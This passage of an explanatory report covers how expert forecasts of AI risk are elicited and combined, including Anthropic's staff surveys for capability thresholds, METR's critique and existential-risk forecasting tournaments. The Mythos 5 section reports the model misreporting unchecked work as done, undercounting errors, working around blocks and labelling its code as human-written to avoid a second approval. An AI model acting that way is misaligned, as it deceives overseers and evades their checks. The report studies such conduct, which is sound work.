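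Low scores are normal. Hanea and Nane plot the scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006, and 73% are below 0.05. When everyone on a panel scores terribly, the formula can give all the weight to the least bad expert, and Hanea and Nane think equal weights are much better in that case.

Hanea and Nane also warn against reading much into differences between good scores. In one of their examples, two experts give the same ranges and differ only in four best guesses. One expert's four guesses match the true values exactly, which puts those values in a different bin and gives that expert a score of 0.39, compared with 0.83 for the other. Hanea and Nane consider both experts well calibrated. But because the weights depend directly on the scores, the expert who got four answers exactly right would have only about half as much influence as the other.

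Seed questions can also be less independent than the formula assumes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that when one cause affects many answers, well-calibrated experts look miscalibrated. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. He estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions used in three real studies held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

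AI seed questions seem especially prone to this problem, since one unexpectedly strong model could exceed everyone's forecasts on a dozen benchmarks at once. If Expert B's ten questions carried only as much information as six independent ones, replacing 2N with 12 would raise the score from 0.0001 to about 0.005, which is over 50 times as high but still poor. Calleo calculates that if the correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, no number of them carries more information than about 15 independent questions. Seed questions on chip supply, AI spending and security incidents would therefore add more than another ten about benchmarks.

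### Whether the weights help

Early tests of Cooke's model overstated its performance. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these tests scored the weighted panel with the same formula and seed questions used to set the weights. On that kind of test, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies.

They then cross-validated the result by setting the weights with 80% of a study's seed questions, scoring both combinations on the remaining 20%, and repeating this for every possible split. On this test, performance weights scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur about once in a thousand tries. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis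 to 49 studies, and performance weights scored better in 42.

Performance weighting's wins came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The information gained from narrower ranges more than made up for the modest loss in calibration.

With ten seed questions, however, the 80% split leaves only two for the test, too few to penalize overconfidence much. When Colson and Cooke used half the questions to set the weights and half to test them, performance weights beat equal weights in 22 of 33 studies. Perhaps weights based on fewer questions are less reliable, or the longer test penalized narrow ranges more. Either way, an analyst who is more worried about missing a catastrophe than about giving a vague answer has some reason to prefer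 equal weights.

Colson and Cooke also cite an earlier analysis of 75 million out-of-sample predictions, in which the performance-weighted panel's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's 74% of the time. Cooke's formula doesn't reward closeness to the truth, so this result doesn't depend on his choice of score.

Critics have found weaker effects. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and predicted it from the rest. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Two later analyses used the same approach. The larger one covered 40 studies and found no significant difference.

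Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and give an example with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weight. If the analyst removes one tails and uses the remaining tosses to predict it, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the panel's forecast of tails falls from 50% to 32%. Removing one heads lowers the forecast of heads by the same amount. The bias is real, but the example doesn't show how large the advantage of performance weights would be without it.

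Bolger and Rowe (2015) questioned the practice of weighting experts in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. Cooke (2015) replied under the same title that they had ignored a large public record of experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the matter. In *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, Morgan (2015) shared some of Bolger and Rowe's doubts about seed questions but didn't accept that policymakers need a single combined answer.

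Performance weights depend on a handful of questions, so a sensible analyst reports the result with both performance weights and equal weights. If the two results would lead to different decisions, the decision-maker should know that the decision depends on which experts the analyst trusted.

### Formulas for combining answers

Two formulas are common for combining probabilities. In both, w is an expert's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The first averages the probabilities:

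P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The second averages the log odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

For small probabilities, they can give very different results. These examples use equal weights:

| Three experts' answers | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
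| 0.1%, 5%, 20% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.001%, 5%, 20% | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 60% | 21.7% | 4.1% |

The average of probabilities depends mostly on the highest answer. In the second row, the lowest answer falls by a factor of 100, which hardly changes that average but cuts the log-odds result by more than three-quarters. A single answer of 0% would make the log-odds result zero, whatever the other experts answered.

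Averaging probabilities makes sense if one of the experts is right and the analyst can't tell which. The main theoretical argument for averaging log odds instead is that the result is the same whether the experts' answers are updated on new evidence before or after they are combined. Suppose a test result is ten times more probable if the event is coming than if it isn't, so everyone's odds should rise tenfold. For the three experts in the first row, averaging log odds gives 19% in either order. Averaging probabilities gives 36% if the update comes first and 48% if it comes afterwards.

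Hardly anyone could defend a takeover probability of 0.001% over one of 0.1%, but the average of log-odds depends heavily on that difference, so it is risky as the only summary. The average of probabilities is a better headline figure, reported alongside the log-odds average and the individual answers. If the panel splits into two opposed camps, both averages may be figures that no panelist believes.

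The analyst should combine experts' date ranges by averaging the probabilities that they give to each year, not the end points. If one expert is 90% sure that a threshold will be crossed in 2027 or 2028 and another is 90% sure that it will be 2037 or 2038, averaging the end points gives 2032 to 2033, a narrow range that both consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities. Colson and Cooke report that averaging end points gave significantly miscalibrated results in 18 of 33 studies.

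Even an analyst who wants only a best guess gets a better one by combining experts' full distributions than by averaging their medians. In a study that Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi describe, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the true figure of 200. Across 570 such questions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights.

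### Events without precedent

Nobody can check whether experts who do well on seed questions also do well on questions about takeover. The cross-validation studies don't test this, since they use some seed questions to predict performance on others. Hanea and Nane say that one of the model's main assumptions is that performance on seed questions carries over to the questions of interest.

There is good evidence that, within a field, some people are reliably better than their colleagues at saying how uncertain they are. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. If good scores were luck, the shuffled panels would have looked like the real ones, but the real panels varied far more than chance could explain.

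The evidence is less encouraging when the task changes. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Estimating takeover risk largely requires the second skill, because it involves judging how likely one step is if another has happened.

The format of the questions is also a problem, because Cooke's model is for quantities with a range of possible values, such as a count or a date. A version for the probabilities of events exists, but Hanea and Nane say that it has had few applications and needs many more seed questions, and they advise against mixing the two kinds of question. A panel could therefore weight its experts by their answers to seed questions about benchmark scores and use those weights for the 40-project question, which has the same form. But it would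 be hard to justify using them for the chance that a capable model would defeat human resistance.

The best seed questions are predictions about the subject itself that resolve soon after the panel meets, such as the results of evaluations due for publication the next month. Questions about past results are the usual fallback, but in AI many experts will have read the answers. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions if there are no more than 35 other questions and the workshop lasts at least a day.

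Equal weights are easier to defend for the later steps towards takeover. Poor seed scores are still informative there, because an expert whose 90% ranges for next month's results usually miss has given no reason to trust their narrower ranges on less familiar questions.

Some experts may not have a definite probability to report. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* makes this point about climate scientists, drawing on decision theory. If an expert says "somewhere between 1% and 30%" and has no view about which values in that range are more likely, the analyst should record the range, because a single figure would not reflect what the expert believes.

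### Questions that may never resolve

Scoring a forecast normally requires an outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If no takeover happens by 2030, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 5% scores 0.0025, but that single outcome isn't enough to tell which of them understood the risk better. If a takeover did happen, probably nobody would score the forecasts.

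Reciprocal scoring lets the organiser score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Each forecaster also predicts the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters, and the organiser rewards those who come closest. If forecasters expect the other group to be careful and well informed, their own best estimate is a good prediction of its answer, so they have a reason to think hard.

The weakness is that this method rewards forecasters for agreeing. Someone who has private evidence for 20% but expects the others to say 3% will score best by predicting 3%. The scoring also doesn't penalise a blind spot that both groups share. The organiser should therefore also ask for each forecaster's own probability and keep the two answers separate.

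Another solution is to let a panel settle the question later. This suits vague questions, such as which of several descriptions best matches AI progress, because the panel will have seen what happened. Forecasters then have to predict the panel's verdict, including the effect of its biases.

The Forecasting Research Institute first reported 23% as the probability of "rapid" progress, but the figure was a predicted share of votes on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It can't be converted into a probability, because forecasters with very different beliefs can predict the same share. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", which implies almost no chance that most of the panel will. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will, which also gives an average share of 23%.

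A better question would have been, "What is the probability that more than half the panel will choose 'rapid'?" The answer would be a real probability, and the vote in 2030 would settle the question. The same kind of mismatch came up in a dispute about sea-level rise. Hylke de Vries, replying to critics, objected that a study had reported a distribution for total rise over the century when its experts had been asked about rates in the year 2100.

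Organisers can also score part of a chain of reasoning. A forecaster might give the chance that some model passes the 40-project test by the end of 2027, and then the chance of a takeover if one does. Organisers can score the first forecast in the usual way if somebody runs the test, but they may never be able to score the second, so they have to judge it by the reasons the expert gives.

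## Staff surveys in place of saturated tests

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, which was then the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Most of the relevant tests had saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey followed none of the formal protocols for expert elicitation.

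The tests had been useful for earlier, weaker models. Anthropic reports these results for Opus 4.6:

- It made a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours.
- It made a program for training a small language model 34 times faster, against a threshold of 4 times.
- It scored 0.612 on a set of scaled-down research projects. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out the threshold.

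It still fell short on the hardest version of a forecasting task and on writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66% of the complex checks but needed 90%.

These tests could give reassurance only if the model failed them, because an entry-level researcher also has to manage vague projects that last for weeks. A model that passed might or might not be able to do the job. The speedup result also depended on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold but only 190-fold with the standard one, so better software could evidently make the same model much more capable within months.

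### What the 16 employees answered

The survey asked participants whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools had a more than 50% chance of turning Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace one.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that conflicted with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

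The follow-up reduced the number of positive answers from five to none. If the 16 were a random sample of technical staff, five positive answers would suggest that between 11% and 59% of all technical staff held that view, and none would suggest that at most about 17% did. Neither figure is the probability that the model could do the job, because colleagues who use the same tools and hear the same stories can all make the same mistake.

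Anthropic had not decided beforehand what result would count as crossing the threshold. It expected that a model above the threshold would get "many" positive answers from most or all parts of the company, which leaves open whether five out of 16 is many. Choosing respondents was also difficult, because heavy users know a model best but their work may be unusually easy to automate. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people from infrastructure and general research, some of whom may have had less experience with the model.

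Participants estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. They also described its weaknesses, including poor taste in finding simple solutions and difficulty revising a plan in light of new information. A separate review of employees' use of the model found many real research tasks that it had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This review is better evidence than the survey because it concerns work the model actually attempted.

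Anthropic called its case that the model had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It already had the security that crossing the threshold would have required, and it published the other requirement, a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A wrong answer from the survey would therefore have changed little in practice.

But in its February risk report, Anthropic used the survey as part of its evidence for a stronger claim, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low" because the model's capabilities were limited. Anthropic also cited the pace of improvement across its models, which it thought, with low confidence, had been fairly steady for a year.

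### The faults METR found

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns this February report, not the August one. METR had access to the survey questions and other private material under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement also let Anthropic veto publication, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing. METR graded each fault as minor, significant or critical, and found no critical ones.

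METR considered the answer options a significant flaw. The lowest-probability option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each estimated a 2% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who each estimated 45%, though only the 2% estimates would support a rating of "very low".

The wording may also have steered people towards low answers. The survey's title referred to the safety level at stake, and participants read in the opening line that the survey was a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated these problems as minor.

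It gave the same grade to the selective follow-up. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, though METR had seen only summaries of these conversations and had no particular reason to suspect strong pressure. The selective follow-up arguably deserved a more severe grade, because it biases a survey even if nobody feels any pressure. If one in five participants misunderstood the question, regardless of their answer, then about two of the 11 who said "unlikely" also misunderstood it, but nobody followed up with them.

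One of the five did not give a direct answer, even after the follow-up. Anthropic counted the response as a no and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the original version of its review, METR called this a significant fault. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

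METR rated the small sample a minor fault. That seems right, since a hundred people choosing from the same options still couldn't have shown whether the probability was 2% or 45%.

Two of the significant faults were in the argument built on the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for automated research in other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as one based on comparing models with human experts in several fields. Anthropic also assumed that risk would be low as long as AI could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, and that progress could then speed up enormously.

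Suppose choosing directions takes 10% of a research team's time and AI makes the other 90% almost instantaneous. If computing power weren't a bottleneck, the team would finish its projects up to ten times faster. Its members could still truthfully report that the model couldn't replace any of them.

### How well people judge AI's help

METR's remaining significant objection was that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. It based this on its early 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task.

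| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the trial | 24% less |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured increase in time had a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong, and the outside experts were even further off.

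By these figures, the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80). If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, the median answer in the Opus 4.6 survey, a doubling of productivity, would mean a real gain of about a third. Nobody knows whether they did, and they were using a much newer model.

The slowdown result is out of date. In February 2026, METR published results from a repeat of the trial with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the estimate unreliable and thought it probably understated the speedup, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Such trials get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

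The developers in the first trial overrated AI. If Anthropic's employees had the same bias, they would have overrated Opus 4.6, and their "no" would be more reassuring than it looks. But the employees had to make a different kind of judgment, predicting what other people could get out of the model with three months of work on its tools. METR was especially sceptical of such predictions from people who had not spent much time with the model. The trial is good evidence that the survey answers could be far off, but it does little to show whether they overrated or underrated the model.

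### Why METR still agreed

Despite these faults, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if its only evidence had been Anthropic's report.

Some of the extra evidence came from METR's own tests, including its time-horizon estimates. Anthropic also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how employees used the model and scores on a capability index. METR found this material helpful but still not enough. It also gave weight to the absence of any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a dangerous field during its months on public sale. In its review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) had similarly said that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

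The argument from public use is reasonable. Many companies would profit from automating research, so if Opus 4.6 could do it, someone would probably have succeeded and others would have noticed. But outsiders lack Anthropic's internal tools and computing power, and a company that succeeded might keep it secret.

However, this evidence is available only after a model's release, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release the model. It also doesn't exist for models that developers keep internal, and automated AI research would probably begin with such a model.

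### Mythos Preview: from a survey to one officer's judgment

These limits mattered for Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, so there was no broad public use to learn from. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was also the first model with a METR time horizon above 16 hours, where the estimates become unreliable.

By then Anthropic had dropped the ability to replace an entry-level researcher from its threshold in favour of the two harder alternatives, the ability to replace its whole research staff or to roughly double the pace of progress through automation. It repeated the staff survey with 18 people. Anthropic reports that one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on scaffolding.

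Nobody followed up with the five, and Anthropic published the answers as they stood. That was an improvement, although Anthropic said it suspected the numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6. The samples are too small, and the reported answers too different, for a comparison between the two models to show much. Five out of 18 gave such answers about Mythos Preview, close to the five out of 16 who first did so about Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was clearly more capable.

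The survey question was still about entry-level staff, while the threshold now covered everyone up to the most senior researchers. Even 18 positive answers would not have shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly because of a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The officer had talked to employees and observed their work, and concluded that the model was not close to replacing them. Anthropic conceded that the basis for this judgment was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others. The judgment may well have been better informed than the survey, but outsiders could examine even less of it, since with a survey they can at least count the answers and criticise the questions.

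Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to support the judgment. In one, Mythos Preview finished speeding up some code, then ran about 160 more experiments, many on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. One outside test still showed a difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and implement those four. Mythos Preview had too little time to run many experiments, so its result is a lower limit on what it could do.

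### Turning productivity into progress

This time Anthropic also examined acceleration short of full automation. It used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The recent rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the earlier period ended. On its face, most of that range is above a doubling.

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of its research:

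- The people who made the key advances said in interviews that AI had given them no significant help.
- The index reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it can't show how much that model will speed up later research.
- Early reports that the model had made major discoveries by itself turned out to be exaggerated when Anthropic checked them.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but progress also depends on computing power and doesn't rise in proportion to productivity.

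The first reason is the most direct. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic kept the details of the advances secret, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

The fourth depends on how productivity gains convert into faster progress. Anthropic observed a roughly fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power must be about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is about 2. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. With a power of 0.5, the same gain would double the pace and meet the threshold. In its report on the model, Anthropic does not state the power it used, although the conclusion depends on it.

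The fourfold figure is also uncertain, as it is a geometric mean of widely varying answers from staff, the kind of self-assessment that METR's trial called into question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the figure's meaning is unclear. On one straightforward reading, the model would help Anthropic as much as if all its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour. Redwood Research would "radically shorten" its timelines if it believed that. But an employee who finishes some coding tasks four times faster might report the same number and mean something much less dramatic.

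### Mythos 5 and later models

For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic again relied on its employees' experience and on the absence of a sustained doubling caused by AI. Anthropic supported the first of these with a more systematic record. It used Claude to search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model for mistakes, and grouped them by type:

| Type of mistake | Uses | Share of 886 |
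|---|---|---|
| Stated an unchecked guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or checked when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |

In one case, an employee asked Mythos 5 to monitor a software release. Mythos 5 looked for only one kind of error, reported that all was well, and later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. In another case, it tried to label its code as a person's work because code written by an AI needed a second approval.

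The total of 886 makes these examples more informative than anecdotes, but it doesn't show how much work the model could take over. Anthropic gave no comparable rates for its human researchers, who also state guesses as facts. The counts also don't show what share of tasks the model completed without help. A count of successes, sorted by how long each task would take a person, would come closer to measuring automation. An error rate of a few percent could still allow a large acceleration if people can catch the errors quickly.

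The evidence on the pace of AI progress became harder to check. Mythos 5 exceeded the long-term trend on Anthropic's index by about as much as Mythos Preview had, and Anthropic inferred that progress was not accelerating further. Anthropic also cited internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research, but did not publish them. METR's outside testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

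METR also relied heavily on judgment when it assessed a later Claude model in September, drawing partly on an interview with one Anthropic researcher. An interviewer can ask the researcher to clarify an answer, but one employee is a smaller sample than 16.

### A checklist for staff surveys

Staff surveys can still be worth running because employees see a model fail at real work that no benchmark covers. Each question in this table is based on a weakness in the surveys about Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview or in how Anthropic used them.

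| What to check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Can participants give a probability as low as the claim requires? METR suggests an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. | The lowest option was "under 50%", but the conclusion was "very low" risk. |
| Did the developer say in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold? | Anthropic expected "many" positive answers but set no number. |
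| Does the key question match the current threshold? | The second survey asked about entry-level staff when the threshold covered all researchers. |
| Does the survey ask about faster progress as well as replacement? | The case for Opus 4.6 considered only full automation. |
| Would the wording look neutral to someone who hoped for the opposite result? | A table heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". |
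| Did any follow-up include people who gave reassuring answers, and did the developer publish the answers from before and after? | Anthropic questioned only the five whose answers implied more risk. |
| Do the published totals show missing answers separately? | Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no. |
| How many people took part, what work do they do, and how long had they used the final model? | There were 16 participants, and some of their experience was with earlier versions. |
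| Has anyone compared the participants' estimates with measured work? | Developers in METR's trial thought AI had saved them time when it had cost them time. |
| Would the conclusion hold without evidence from after the release? | METR agreed about Opus 4.6 partly because months of public use had produced no warning signs. |

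## Handling disagreement among forecasters

Employees of one company may agree more than the evidence justifies. But on wider panels, careful people who have read the same arguments give probabilities of an AI catastrophe this century that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and an analyst has to turn their answers into something a board can use.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (some accounts swap these two figures). They answered dozens of questions about AI, nuclear weapons and disease, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results,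 and the AI rows below compare AI experts with superforecasters.

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (over 10% of people die within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. This would fit the forecasts of the strongest believers in AI risk, which were extreme only for the long run. That pattern also fits the believers' own view that little will look unusual until AI becomes very powerful. But they also overestimated how worried the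 other participants were, which is harder to explain without some bias.

The format may also have contributed. One participant doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex subjects, and another often waited more than a week for a reply.

Neither group was a random sample. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on shorter-term questions.

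Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The least worried quarter of the experts therefore gave lower estimates than the median superforecaster.

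Some of the spread may come from how people handle small numbers. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested either group.

### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts), and eleven were experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant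 spent 31.

| Probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, not to the sceptics' arguments.

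Each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap. The organisers chose the participants for their disagreement, so the gap doesn't show how common either view is.

The 20% is a probability of existential catastrophe, not of takeover. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to think takeover was more likely relative to catastrophe as defined.

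### What the two sides disagree about

The sceptics and the concerned group largely agree that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant saw 88%. They differ much more on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

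Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides' different starting points. The sceptics began with base rates, arguing that the world usually changes slowly and that human extinction would require many unlikely steps. The concerned group began with a mechanism in which a more intelligent species arrives and less intelligent ones die out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One concerned participant turned the sceptics' objection around, arguing that it is survival that would require many unlikely steps.

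The two groups also disagreed about whether capable AI systems would cause harm. Sceptics saw little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and thought that killing everyone would be hard even for a very capable system. The concerned group expected systems with very different goals to seek power and resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap, since the median forecasts for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were still 1% among sceptics and 32% among the concerned group.

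Finally, the sceptics expected people to notice the danger and respond through safety research, testing and restrictions. The concerned group thought that competition would make developers careless and that the technical problem might be too hard to solve in time.

Tests of capability bear directly on the dispute about timing but much less on the others.

### Events that would move each side

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change the participants' estimates. The organisers turned the best into forecasting questions that would resolve by 2030. Participants estimated the chance of each event and the existential risk if it happened, and the organisers calculated the risk if it didn't. The table shows rounded median answers.

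| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / doesn't | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
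| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Technologies that could cause extinction come within reach | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about evaluators was the best at bringing the sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. The sceptics' estimates are so low that even a large proportional change in them barely affects this gap. If evaluators found such a model, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, and the ratio between the two medians would fall from about 230 to 25. The break-ins of 2026 don't settle the question by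 themselves, because it also covers copying and avoiding shutdown.

No single question could have done much more to resolve the disagreement. A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold after hearing the news, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to any news that would raise the estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

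Several of the most informative questions were about other people's opinions. The median sceptic would go to 1% if superforecasters changed their minds, and the median concerned participant would drop to 6% if respected safety researchers did. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the most likely reason is that such a change would signal surprising new evidence. Updating for that reason is sensible for one person. But if everyone in a camp is watching the same few colleagues, their updates are not independent, so an analyst shouldn't count eleven changed minds as eleven pieces of evidence.

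These conditional estimates are also unstable. The organisers asked twice about a pair of increasingly deadly AI disasters, first in a ten-minute question and later in a more careful one that took about an hour. The concerned group's median risk after such disasters was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the careful one, compared with about 23% if the disasters didn't happen. The definitions differed somewhat, and disasters might provoke a strong response as well as reveal a danger. Still, the group doesn't yet have a reliable estimate of the disasters' effect, because its two answers differ on whether they would raise or lower the risk.

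### Larger panels in 2026

Two newer studies asked many more people about lesser harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as usual. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking and spreading itself, had the highest estimate at 21.5%, which stayed above 10% in a scenario with practical safeguards.

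That 21.5% is hardly comparable with the concerned group's 20%, although the numbers are close. "Catastrophic" in the Delphi study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

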